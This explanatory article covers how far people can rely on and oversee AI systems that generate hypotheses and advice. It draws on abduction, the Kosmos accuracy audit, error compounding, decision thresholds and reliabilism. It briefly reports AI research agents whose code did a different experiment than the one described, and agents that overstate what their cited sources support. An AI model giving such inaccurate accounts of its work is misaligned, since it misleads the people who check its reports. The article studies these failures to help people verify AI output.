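# Reliability and oversight of AI systems that produce hypotheses and recommendations

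## How generative reasoning systems differ from calculation tools

A generative reasoning system is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that composes explanations, hypotheses, arguments or advice for open questions. Analysts ask such systems why a figure changed, physicians ask what might be wrong with a patient, and laboratory scientists ask which experiment to run next. Reliability researchers study how often a given kind of output is correct under given conditions. Oversight researchers look for ways for people to notice, correct or stop errors before they cause harm.

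Most people learned to trust computers by using calculation tools, such as pocket calculators. A calculation tool computes a specified function, so its output is right or wrong by that specification. If a manager types 17 × 23 into a chat window, the rules of multiplication determine that the answer is 391, and anyone can check it by adding 340 and 51.

Suppose the manager types "why did sales fall in the north?" and attaches the sales figures. A competitor may have opened nearby, deliveries may have run late, or a price rise may have put customers off. Head office may also have moved two large accounts to another region's books, in which case nobody bought less. Several of these explanations may be true at once. All of them are consistent with the figures, but the figures aren't enough to establish any of them, so a careful analyst could defend more than one answer.

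### Deduction, induction and abduction

Deduction is inference in which the conclusion holds in every situation where the premises hold. For example, if all the northern shops closed for the first week of March, and the Leeds shop is a northern shop, then the Leeds shop closed that week. Logicians call this kind of inference truth-preserving, and it includes multiplication.

Induction is inferring a general rule, or the next case, from observed cases. For example, if northern sales fell in each of the last six Januaries, we might infer that they will fall next January. Abduction, a term from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, is inferring a hypothesis that would explain a fact. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) gives its form: A would lead to B; B has happened; therefore, tentatively, A. As a deduction this is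 a fallacy, because many different As could lead to the same B. A wet lawn suggests rain, but a sprinkler could also have wetted it.

Induction and abduction are both ampliative, meaning that their conclusions go beyond their premises. The manager wants this added content from the second request, but it can be false even when every figure in the spreadsheet is correct, and new information can overturn it at any time.

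A reasoner who has several hypotheses will usually go on to compare them. The philosopher Gilbert Harman made this step known in 1965 as inference to the best explanation. Probability theory has a version of it, in which the probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e is proportional to two factors:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

The first factor is how probable the evidence would be if h were true, and the second is how probable h was beforehand. With invented numbers, a new competitor would make the fall in sales very likely (0.8), but one is unlikely to have opened unnoticed (0.05), so the product is 0.04. Late deliveries would make the fall less likely (0.3) but are common (0.4), so the product is 0.12. Late deliveries are therefore three times as probable, although a competitor would explain the fall better. The 0.05 and the 0.4 are not in the quarter's sales figures, so somebody has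 to supply them from another source.

### How a language model composes an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. During basic training, software runs text through the network and adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. To answer a request, the software turns the request into tokens and runs them through the network, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, randomly selects one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it selects a token that marks the end of the answer.

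A setting called temperature controls the draw. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is about 2.7 times as probable as the other at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times as probable at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the top token. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reports that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly because low temperatures can trap a model in repetitive loops. At the recommended temperatures, the same question can receive different answers on different runs.

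A model uses this same procedure to answer 17 × 23. A current model will almost always produce 391, because training has made that continuation highly probable. Unlike a calculator's circuit, however, the procedure does not guarantee that answer.

Developers turn a language model into what they call a reasoning model through further training with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. This method rewards correct responses, whereas the older reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards responses that people prefer. In the newer method, the model generates attempts at a problem with a known answer, a program checks each result against that answer, and training raises the probability of the text that led to correct results. Models trained this way write long intermediate passages before they answer. Floridi and colleagues describe these passages as a scratchpad of hidden tokens,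 which the model produces by the same token-by-token mechanism as the rest of its output. The scratchpad helps because later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the model can use a partial result in the next step once it has written it down.

This training needs an answer key, which nobody has for the northern sales, so any gain there has to carry over from problems that do have one. How far it carries over is unclear. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani et al., 2026) tested eight language models on 27 sets of abductive problems. On the 21 sets that supply all the evidence at the outset, it compared the models' performance with and without an instruction to write out their reasoning. The instruction helped when models had to derive the explanation by chaining pieces of evidence, but it often hurt when they had to propose a hypothesis freely. Because this finding is about prompting, it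 bears only indirectly on training.

Many systems now work as agents, in which software runs a language model in a loop with other programs. The model writes a request, such as code or a search query. The software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a chemistry task that shows how much exact work this allows. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude Opus 5 raw instrument files in an undocumented format. The model wrote code to decode one of them and, before analyzing anything, tested the decoding by reproducing the instrument's own recorded totals for all 2,664 scans. It had more trouble with interpretation. On a related file, it first concluded that four peaks in a spectrum had disappeared, but a second check found that only two had.

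An agent given the manager's question might run code over 40,000 invoice lines and find a fall of 12.4 percent, then search the news, find that a competitor opened a shop in May, and attribute the fall to the competitor. The 12.4 percent figure is as reliable as a calculator's result because a calculation tool produced it. The agent reached its explanation by abductive inference, and the precision of the figure is not evidence for that explanation.

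### Cheap and costly verification

How a system arrived at a hypothesis would matter little if every hypothesis could be tested quickly and conclusively, and some fields come close to this. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, but the length and strangeness of the argument no longer matter. Anthropic noted in August 2026 that most recent AI discoveries had come in areas where verification is relatively fast. It gave the example of the Erdős problems, questions left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some had been open for decades, and AI agents were solving several a month.

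Program search has the same advantage. Duede and Friedman's *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* describes a system for online bin packing, which means fitting items of different sizes into as few containers as possible as they arrive one at a time. A language model wrote candidate packing rules as code. An evaluator ran each rule on a test sequence, discarded any that overfilled a container, and scored the rest by the number of containers they used. High-scoring rules went back into the prompt as examples. After about a million cycles, the system had a rule nobody had considered before, which packs items tightly but avoids leaving small, unusable gaps. The language model could be wrong most of the time with almost no harm to the result, because the evaluator caught the failures.

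Biology has no such evaluator. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where a check costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. In the protein experiment in Anthropic's report, Claude models designed 1,320 small proteins meant to attach to 15 targets and screened them by computer for the ability to bind. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins, which takes weeks. They found that 354 bound, or about 27 percent, well above the 10 to 15 percent typical of such campaigns. Even so, nearly three in four designs passed the computer screen and failed in the laboratory, and binding is only an early step towards a drug.

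The sales question may be harder to check than either, because nobody can rerun the quarter without the competitor. The manager can look for more evidence, such as whether customers near the new shop left first, or change something now and watch the results, but no available test would be conclusive. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that large numbers of machine-generated hypotheses may hinder science if the means of checking them do not keep up. The same applies to a sales department, where a system can produce twenty explanations in the time it takes to telephone one customer.

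### Whether the models perform abduction

Researchers disagree about whether a language model that offers an explanation has made an abductive inference or has only produced text that resembles one. Floridi and colleagues take the second view. Asked why a car will not start on a cold morning, a model may list a weak battery and thick oil and then choose the battery, much as a mechanic would. On their account, the model follows the pattern of the many written explanations it was trained on, including naming a preferred explanation at the end, without understanding cars. They add that a model generates candidate explanations without testing them against the world, and that it tends to offer one even when the right response would be to say that more information is needed. They advise readers to treat the result like the opinion of an anonymous forum poster.

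Several of the failures that Floridi and colleagues cite are dated, since they come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which current models far outperform. Their main argument is about how the models work and does not depend on scores. However, saying that a model samples the next token describes how it produces output without explaining what computation inside the network sets the probabilities. That computation might include something that deserves to be called inference. Floridi and colleagues concede that their choice between "stochastic" and "abductive" may not capture every nuance.

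Arthur supplies evidence for the opposing view. In an online experiment, 120 people each saw the beginning and end of short stories and chose which of two hypotheses better explained what happened in between. Seven reasoning models answered the same 160 items. Controlling for item length, the models wrote more reasoning tokens on items that took people longer, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.55. Errors also overlapped, with people answering correctly on 82.5 percent of the items that the model DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8 percent of those it got wrong. Arthur argues that a hard syllogism looks hard, so a model could learn to write more in response, but an abductive item has no visible sign of difficulty, so the extra effort must come from a real search among explanations.

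The correlations are solid enough, but the conclusion goes further than they support. An item with two nearly equal hypotheses will slow people down and lengthen a model's text, whatever process produces each effect. DeepSeek V3, a model without reasoning training, also showed a correlation (0.20), and the experiment could not reliably distinguish it from its reasoning counterpart. Arthur presents the alignment as an empirical regularity and does not claim a shared mechanism.

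The experiment also gave the models both hypotheses, so it tested only whether they could choose an explanation, and abduction also involves generating one. Salimi and colleagues tested the two abilities separately, partly on the collection of stories from which Arthur drew. One model, Qwen-3.5-27B, picked the better explanation 92 percent of the time. When it had to write an explanation itself, a judging model accepted 53 percent. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since guessing gets half the choices right, and the judge marked each written explanation against a single reference, so a sensible alternative could count as an error. In a more telling task, evidence about who was behind a cyberattack arrived over four to six turns, and the models rarely revised their first hypothesis. This is roughly what Floridi and colleagues would predict, although the experimenters had switched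 the models' built-in reasoning off or to its minimum. An earlier survey from the same group, *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), concluded that abductive reasoning in language models "remains at an early stage".

For someone deciding whether to act on an explanation, this dispute matters less than its intensity suggests. People's abductive inferences can also lead from true premises to false conclusions. Arthur's participants chose wrongly about one time in five when choosing between only two options. Even if language models were proved to reason exactly as people do, their hypotheses would still need checking, as human hypotheses do.

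### Instruments or discoverers

A related public dispute began in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that its molecular biology laboratory had made a first discovery. According to O'Donnell's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (MIT Technology Review, 2026), a system of 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours and flagged a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had cataloged the pattern. The biologist Lucas Harrington objected that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what the cluster does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen then said that his team had already found the pattern. His team had also been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).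 Anthropic denies that its system learned from those conversations.

In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), who leads scientific work at Google DeepMind, describes AI as an instrument in the line of the telescope and the microscope, "a powerful tool, to be certain, but a tool nonetheless". Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, reaches a similar conclusion on ethical grounds. Pennock argues that an AI research agent cannot be an author because it cannot bear moral responsibility for its contribution, and also rejects calling it a "scientist".

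Duede and Friedman argue that AI systems can make discoveries, without making strong claims about the machines' abilities. Their opponents hold that a discoverer needs competence in the field, awareness of the limits of that competence, and broad knowledge of the domain. Duede and Friedman answer with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed a recurring bit of "scruff" on a radio telescope's chart. She could not explain it and did not know whether it mattered. The signal came from the first known pulsar, and almost everyone agrees that she discovered it. They conclude that a discoverer needs to succeed in revealing or closing a gap in knowledge, and that the bin-packing system closed one. On their account, a calculator does not qualify because it only speeds up the solution of problems that people could already solve in principle.

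That last distinction is weaker than the rest of the argument. A person with unlimited time could also write out short programs one by one and score them, so what a person could do in principle does not clearly separate the packing rule from a very long multiplication. The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. Duede and Friedman say that crediting an AI system with a discovery does not make it a scientist, and Pennock's argument is about who must answer for the work. By the gap test, the Anthropic case depends on an ordinary question of fact, whether the pattern was already known. O'Donnell's complaint seems fair. Cutting 200,000 candidates down to a few worth exploring is scientific work, but in an argument about who discovered what, a result can only be a breakthrough or a failure.

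### Judgment inside calculation tools

People who build models may object that the contrast with calculators is too simple. A spreadsheet that forecasts next year's sales uses a growth rate that somebody chose, and a climate simulation uses approximations that its designers chose for clouds too small for its grid. Such tools compute exactly what their specifications require, but they can still be badly wrong about the world because those specifications depend on human judgment.

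A spreadsheet forecast also depends on assumptions, but people can examine them separately from the calculation. The growth rate sits in a cell, where a colleague can find it, dispute it, and change it from 4 to 2 percent to see what happens to the total. People can disagree about the rate while agreeing that the spreadsheet multiplied correctly. When a generative system explains northern sales figures, it makes similar assumptions as it writes, such as which causes to consider, how common late deliveries are, and what to leave out. It may not state these assumptions, and it may make different ones tomorrow. Large simulations can be nearly as hard to inspect, a problem philosophers call epistemic opacity, but engineers can still test their code against a specification.

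A language model with its temperature set to zero is in principle as repeatable as a calculator, so randomness alone does not explain the difference between them. At that setting, the model computes a fixed function defined by its weights, but the manager was asking about the north, not about that function's output.

Some systems fall between calculation tools and generative reasoning systems. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that Kohli describes, predicts which crystal structures are stable and has proposed 380,000 candidates. It learned to approximate quantum-chemical calculations that scientists understand well but that take a lot of computing time. Those calculations define the correct answer, so a chemist with enough computing time can check any single prediction against them. Only laboratory tests can show whether the material, once made, has the predicted properties.

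## Sorting an AI report into the kinds of claim it contains

Suppose the agent that examined the northern sales figures reports to the manager, "Northern sales fell 12.4 percent because a competitor opened in May, and they will keep falling unless you cut prices." That sentence contains five claims, and each needs a different check.

| Kind of claim | In the sales report | What would make it right | How to check it |
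|---|---|---|---|
| Result of data analysis | Sales fell 12.4 percent | The stated calculation, run on these records, gives that figure | Run it again with separately written code |
| Statement from the literature or another source | A competitor opened in May | The shop did open in May | Read the source, then look for independent confirmation |
| Causal or mechanistic interpretation | The opening caused the fall | Without the new shop, sales would have held up better | Look for evidence that rival explanations would not produce, or change something and compare |
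| Prediction | Sales will keep falling | They do fall over a stated period | Fix the measure and the date, then wait |
| Recommendation | Cut prices | By the manager's own values, cutting prices is better than the alternatives | Ask what probability, gain and loss the advice assumes |

Statisticians sort questions in a similar way. Leek and Peng (2015), in *What is the question?*, say the most common error in data analysis is mistaking the type of question. Their example of pure description is the United States census, which counts people so that Congress and the public can use the counts. *Types of Questions* lists six types: descriptive, exploratory, inferential, predictive, causal and mechanistic. Health researchers often use only description, prediction and causal inference, as in the neurology primer *Distinguishing Description, Prediction, and Causal Inference* (2025). AI reports also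 contain statements taken from other people's work, and often advice, so the table needs the two extra rows.

Sorting works best on small pieces, because a sentence can be partly right and partly wrong. Princeton CITP's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* describes a method that splits an AI-written medical conclusion, and an expert's conclusion on the same question, into single-fact statements. The researchers measure how many of the AI's facts agree with the expert's and how many of the expert's key facts the AI covered. The coverage measure catches omissions, which a reader who checks only the AI's statements will miss.

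### How Kosmos assembles a report

Kosmos is an AI system for data-driven research that Edison Scientific released in November 2025. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Kosmos*. A scientist supplies a research objective and a dataset. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten tasks in parallel. A data analysis agent writes and runs code in a notebook, a file that keeps code together with its output, while a literature search agent finds and reads papers. Kosmos then adds summaries of the results to a structured world model, a shared record of the findings so far, and uses it to choose the next cycle's tasks.

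A Kosmos run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, it includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, which produce 42,000 lines of code and cover 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a notebook or a paper.

One Kosmos run used chemical measurements from mouse brains. Researchers had activated neurons that lower body temperature, and the mice that cooled down suffered less brain injury than mice kept warm despite the same activation. Kosmos found that the cooled mice had lower levels of nucleotide precursors and higher levels of finished nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Its literature agent found papers that described nucleotide recycling as an energy-saving response to cold and lack of oxygen. The report combined the two findings into the explanation that recycling helps protect a cooled brain.

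The citations make such a report much easier to check, but they support its numbers more fully than its explanations. A notebook contains the whole argument for a number, but when it is cited for an explanation, it contains only the numbers being explained.

### The audit of 102 statements

Edison Scientific measured the accuracy of 102 statements from three Kosmos reports that it considered representative. It sorted the statements by origin into data analysis, literature review, and interpretation or synthesis. Expert scientists then judged each statement without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for it. They supported 79.4 percent of the statements overall, including 85.5 percent of those from data analysis, 82.1 percent from literature review and 57.9 percent from interpretation or synthesis.

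These percentages reveal the size of each group. Only one set of whole numbers adds up to 102 and reproduces all of them: 47 of 55 data analysis statements, 23 of 28 literature statements and 11 of 19 interpretations. Nineteen is a small sample. A standard 95 percent interval for a proportion, Wilson's, is

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 11 of 19, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 36 to 77 percent. The same formula gives 74 to 92 percent for data analysis and 64 to 92 percent for literature.

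Even so, the gap between analysis and interpretation is probably real. If Kosmos were equally accurate at both, a difference at least this large would occur about 2 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. Both calculations treat the statements as independent, but the statements came from only three reports, so the real uncertainty is larger.

In *Kosmos*, the company's announcement, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) wrote that 79.4 percent of the system's "conclusions" are accurate. "Conclusions" is a generous word, because 83 of the 102 statements were analysis results or statements from the literature, and the overall figure is high mainly because of them. The conclusions themselves were sound 57.9 percent of the time.

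### Checking results and citations

To check a data analysis statement, the evaluators wrote their own analysis and asked whether it supported the statement's central idea. One evaluator exactly reproduced a claim that the correlation between two compounds, betaine and carnosine, dropped from 0.910 to 0.744 after controlling for a third. Another refuted a claim that carnosine in the warm mice was very strongly correlated with the proportion of certain membrane fats, finding only a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance. The agent had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. A reader could not have told from the wording of the two claims which one to doubt.

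Rerunning an analysis shows that the number follows from the data, but not that the analysis was the right one to run. The report may also omit the judgment calls made in the analysis. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that their audit did not assess whether Kosmos had picked the most promising analyses, and add that Kosmos tends to invent unorthodox measures that are often statistically sound but hard to interpret.

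Results also depend on the starting data, and Kosmos worked best on data that scientists had already cleaned and labeled. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), a later test from the same company, gave 13 models the raw data and methods of 20 published biology studies. The best model reproduced 48 percent of the requested results closely enough to preserve their main biological meaning. By October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the top score on the public leaderboard, at 52 percent (Edison Scientific, *BixBench3*, 2026). These scores are not comparable with Kosmos's 85.5 percent, because building a whole analysis from raw files is much harder than getting one statement right.

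Someone also has to confirm that the code matches the method in the text. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an AI research system proposed an addition to an existing model, but the code replaced the model instead. The score was genuine but came from a different experiment than the one proposed. Wang and colleagues checked the links from source to idea, from idea to code and from experiment to claim, and labelled each claim supported, drifted (a confirmed mismatch) or unverifiable.

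They tested their own system against three others. Their counts for those three add up to 344 checks, including 14 confirmed mismatches and 172 cases that the available records could not settle within a fixed audit budget. An unsettled claim may well be true, but a reader who counts such claims as "no error found" will think half of the claims checked are better supported than they are.

With statements from the literature, it is easy to confuse whether the cited source supports the statement with whether the statement is true. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, requires a separate verdict on each. Its checkers may not use a better source found later to justify the original citation, and they count a source that backs only one component of a claim as partial support. The Kosmos audit measured only whether statements were true. Its evaluators searched the literature themselves,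 so the 82.1 percent figure does not measure how often the cited paper supported the statement.

Other tests suggest that this is a common weak point. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports from 14 language models. The links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider scored lowest on factual accuracy, and searching more made accuracy worse. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim between 78 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the system. On another benchmark, with tasks drawn from real use, the best system scored only 65 percent for citation quality.

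The typical fault is an oversimplified conclusion that the cited evidence doesn't really back, which is subtler than an invented source. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) calls this "smoothing". One example from the Kosmos audit is a statement that carnosine has specialized roles at the cell membrane, where it binds metals and removes certain reactive molecules that are not aldehydes. Carnosine does bind metals, but the evaluator found little support for the specialized role at the membrane, and noted that aldehydes are the molecules carnosine seems to be good at removing. Anyone who looked up "carnosine binds metals" would have found plenty of confirmation and might not have checked the rest.

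### Checking interpretations and predictions

The evaluators judged interpretations by whether they were reasonable inferences from the report's findings. They accepted the claim that a link between betaine and carnosine, seen only in the cooled mice, depended on temperature. The same neurons had been activated in both groups of mice, which differed only in whether they cooled down, so the experiment had already ruled out neuron activation alone as the explanation.

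The evaluator rejected the report's interpretation of the membrane fats. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0 percent of one class of membrane fats in cooled mice and 30.0 percent in warm ones, and the report presented this shift as a mechanism for adapting to cold. But the untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6 percent, and did not differ significantly from either group. The evaluator also doubted that so small a change could preserve the membrane's function. The percentages may all be correct, but they do not establish a mechanism.

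Some interpretations fail because the dataset lacks the information needed to answer the question, however it is analyzed. For example, Kosmos tried to rule out that the cooled brains were making nucleotides from scratch. That was a question about rates of production, but its data only showed how much of each substance was present at one moment.

A claim that one thing causes another also differs from a claim about how it does so. In a study of scarring in the heart muscle, Kosmos used Mendelian randomization, which treats inherited gene variants as a natural experiment because people receive them at random at conception. If people whose variants raise the level of a protein also have less scarring, the protein probably reduces scarring, provided that the variants do not affect the heart in some other way. Kosmos and human analysts both identified the protein SOD2, with effect estimates of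 −0.231 and −0.258. Kosmos then proposed that one variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule attaches to the gene's messenger RNA, but current prediction databases show no such site at that position. The causal claim can be true even if this mechanism is wrong, so a reader should record the two claims separately.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) counts an answer as cautious if it acknowledges that the evidence is insufficient to establish a cause, names the specific obstacles, such as a missing control group, and proposes a further test. If a report asserts a cause from a correlation and does none of these, readers have to assess the claim themselves. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) is stricter, arguing that agents may inspect data and explain methods but should not supply causal conclusions, which should rest on data, explicit assumptions, formal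 algorithms and expert decisions. By that rule, the SOD2 estimate would count as a causal conclusion, because a formal method with known assumptions produced it, while the binding site would remain a suggestion. This rule seems sensible, as long as people still read the suggestions.

The SOD2 finding is still some way from a treatment. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends labeling each claim with the highest level it has reached: computational candidate, laboratory support, independent replication, causal mechanism or medical use. Even claims at the first level vary in reliability. When Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology in *When AI Does Science*, they found one well supported, one uncertain and one false.

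The audit had no category for predictions, although readers will find them worded as descriptions. In a run on solar cells, Kosmos found that devices failed when the air held more than about 60 grams of water per cubic meter during a heating step. This finding describes existing devices, but an engineer who uses it as a rule for the next batch is predicting that the same limit will apply, and only new devices can test that.

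An agent's forecast can be right even when its explanation is false. Northern sales, for example, may keep falling as the agent predicted, but because deliveries are still late. "Sales will recover if you cut prices" predicts the effect of an action, so it depends on the causal claim being right. A good record of forecasting sales under the old prices is little evidence that this prediction is correct.

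### How errors combine along a chain

The nucleotide explanation needs a measured change, a published fact about recycling and an inference that connects them. Most conclusions worth acting on have a similar structure. If errors are independent, the chance that one statement of each kind holds is

0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579 ≈ 0.41

So a system can get four out of five statements right and still reach conclusions that are wrong more than half the time. This estimate is uncertain because the sample of interpretations was small, and the product ranges from 25 to 54 percent across that sample's interval.

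Errors in a Kosmos report are unlikely to be independent, since all the agents share one dataset and one world model. A mix-up in the mouse data can make several statements wrong at once, and an error in a summary can affect later tasks. When errors cluster in this way, some conclusions contain two or three of them, so for the same three accuracy rates, more conclusions contain none than if errors were independent. The share of conclusions with no errors cannot exceed the lowest of the three rates, 58 percent. It also cannot fall below 0.855 + 0.821 + 0.579 − 2, or about 25 percent, which is the share when no conclusion contains more than one error.

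The audit's instructions narrow this range. Evaluators of interpretations received a summary of the context and had to assume that it was correct, so the 57.9 percent is already conditional on sound premises. The calculation then becomes

P(all three hold) = P(data and literature both right) × P(interpretation right, given that both are)

Only the first factor now depends on how errors cluster. It must lie between 0.676 and 0.821, which puts the product between 39 and 48 percent. The simple figure of 41 percent, which assumes independence, is in that range, so the assumption causes less error here than one might expect.

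There are better reasons to think the true figure is lower. The evaluators tested only whether inferences were reasonable, and a reasonable inference can still be false. Kosmos also builds its reports around striking results, which mistakes can produce, as when the mouse mix-up turned a weak correlation into a very strong one. The statements supporting a headline finding may therefore be less accurate than the average statement in the report.

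Results from Koch and colleagues show that applying the multiplication mechanically can mislead. Averaged over the 13 models, 30 percent of outputs one step from the raw data passed, compared with 44 percent at two steps and 24 percent at three or more. If all steps were equally hard and every error carried forward, the rate would fall at each step. The rise at two steps suggests that some kinds of output are easier than others, and perhaps that a later result can be correct despite a small earlier error. For instance, a list of the genes that changed most might be right even if some of the underlying counts are slightly off.

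### From a belief to a recommendation

A person who accepts the whole chain still has to decide what to do. That takes values as well as evidence. Let p be the chance that the hypothesis is true, B the gain from acting if it is, and C the loss from acting if it is not, with both measured against doing nothing. The expected value of acting is p·B − (1 − p)·C, so acting is worthwhile when

p·B > (1 − p)·C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

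If the possible gain and loss are equal, a claim is worth acting on when it is more than 50 percent likely to be true. If the gain is nine times the loss, the threshold falls to 10 percent, so a laboratory can sensibly spend an afternoon testing a hypothesis that is probably false.

In this example, which uses invented figures, two people sell the same products in the north. One manages a region for a large chain, and the other owns a single franchised shop. Both have read the agent's report, made some phone calls and estimated a 40 percent chance that the competitor caused the fall. For each, a price cut would bring in £30,000 if the competitor did cause it and lose £15,000 if not.

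The regional manager can absorb a loss of £15,000, so the calculation can use the actual sums. The expected gain is 0.4 × £30,000 = £12,000 and the expected loss is 0.6 × £15,000 = £9,000. The manager should cut prices, because the 40 percent chance of success is above the threshold of one third. The shop owner would miss a loan payment after losing £15,000 and might have to close, which she considers as bad as losing £40,000 would be for someone with savings. Her expected loss is 0.6 × £40,000 = £24,000, twice her expected gain. Her threshold is 57 percent, so she should leave her prices alone.

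Neither has misread the evidence, so neither should try to change the other's decision by going over the sales figures again. New evidence would lead them to the same decision only if it moved the probability above 57 percent, where both should act, or below 33 percent, where neither should.

An agent that writes "cut prices" to both of them has assumed values for B and C, even if its report doesn't state them. Readers can ask for these values, substitute their own and see whether the advice changes. The formula also considers only two options, and there is often a cheaper third. Cutting the price of a few products for a month would risk much less money and give both sellers a better estimate of p.

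## Finding a ground for relying on an AI conclusion

Both sellers in the pricing example needed a value for p, the chance that the agent's explanation was true, and they estimated it partly by making phone calls. Someone who has only the report must decide how far to trust the agent. When an accountant presents a figure, a client can ask to see the working or rely on the accountant's record of sound accounts. Philosophers disagree about whether people need to see an AI system's working to believe its output, or whether a good record can be enough.

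### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know every element that matters to justifying its result. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) distinguish two forms of this ignorance. A person may lack access to the steps, perhaps because the computer discards them as fast as it generates them. Even with full access, she may be unable to survey them, that is, to check each one in the time she has.

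Opacity is therefore relative to a person. A program that prints a greeting is not opaque to an engineer who knows the processor's circuits. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque if human limits prevent anyone from knowing all the relevant steps. Language models fit this description, even when developers publish the weights. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs at least that many multiplications, and a person doing one a second would need more than 3,000 years to check a single token.

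Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, adds that a trained neural network lacks even the compact description of its algorithm that engineers have for a simulation.

### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism, a theory that Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to understand the process. For example, people justifiably believe what they see without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism applies the theory to computers, holding that a belief is justified if it is based on a reliable computer simulation. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends this to machine learning and treats reliability as a propensity, which means that the system would usually be right over an appropriate range of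 cases, not just that it has been right so far by luck.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the code correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation compares the results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build different models and see which results they share. Two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one of them tracking individuals, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak but differed by 5 to 10 percent on how many people it would infect. The timing is therefore better supported than the size.
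- A history of success and failure. Good methods survive, and bad ones serve as warnings. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.
- Expert knowledge. People who know the subject judge the assumptions and whether the results fall in a believable range.

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic. But they give experts more weight in fields such as climate science, where validation data are scarce. Durán later calls these sources reliability indicators and adds social ones, such as open debate and replication. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) would also count complementarity as an indicator, meaning that a person and a system do better together than either alone.

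These indicators are harder to obtain for the sales agent. Little can be verified, because no equation defines the correct explanation of a fall in sales. Validation would need past falls whose causes later became clear. A robustness check could ask several models the same question, but they may share errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so agreement among them would have been poor evidence that an answer was correct.

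The theory also has gaps. Durán and Formanek require a researcher who relies on an indicator to have reasons for thinking it reliable, but they admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), the theory does not help when a person and a system disagree and nobody knows which is more reliable.

Durán's main example of an unjustified output comes from a face classifier. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, the probability that the network ranks a random criminal's photo above a random non-criminal's. Durán denies that this justifies calling anyone a criminal, because the network has no connection to established knowledge about crime. The conclusion is right, but the reason is hard to reconcile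 with reliabilism, because a reliabilist would have to call the network reliable if it were right about most new people. A better reliabilist answer is that a score on one set of photos is weak evidence of accuracy on other people, and that the score will probably fall without any known link between faces and crime. On this view, background science matters because it helps predict accuracy.

### The demand for transparency

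Under Durán's definition of the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that account. The view's appeal is partly moral. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) gives the example of a computer system that rejects a credit card application without explanation. An applicant who asks why wants reasons that would justify the decision, which a causal history of the computation would not supply.

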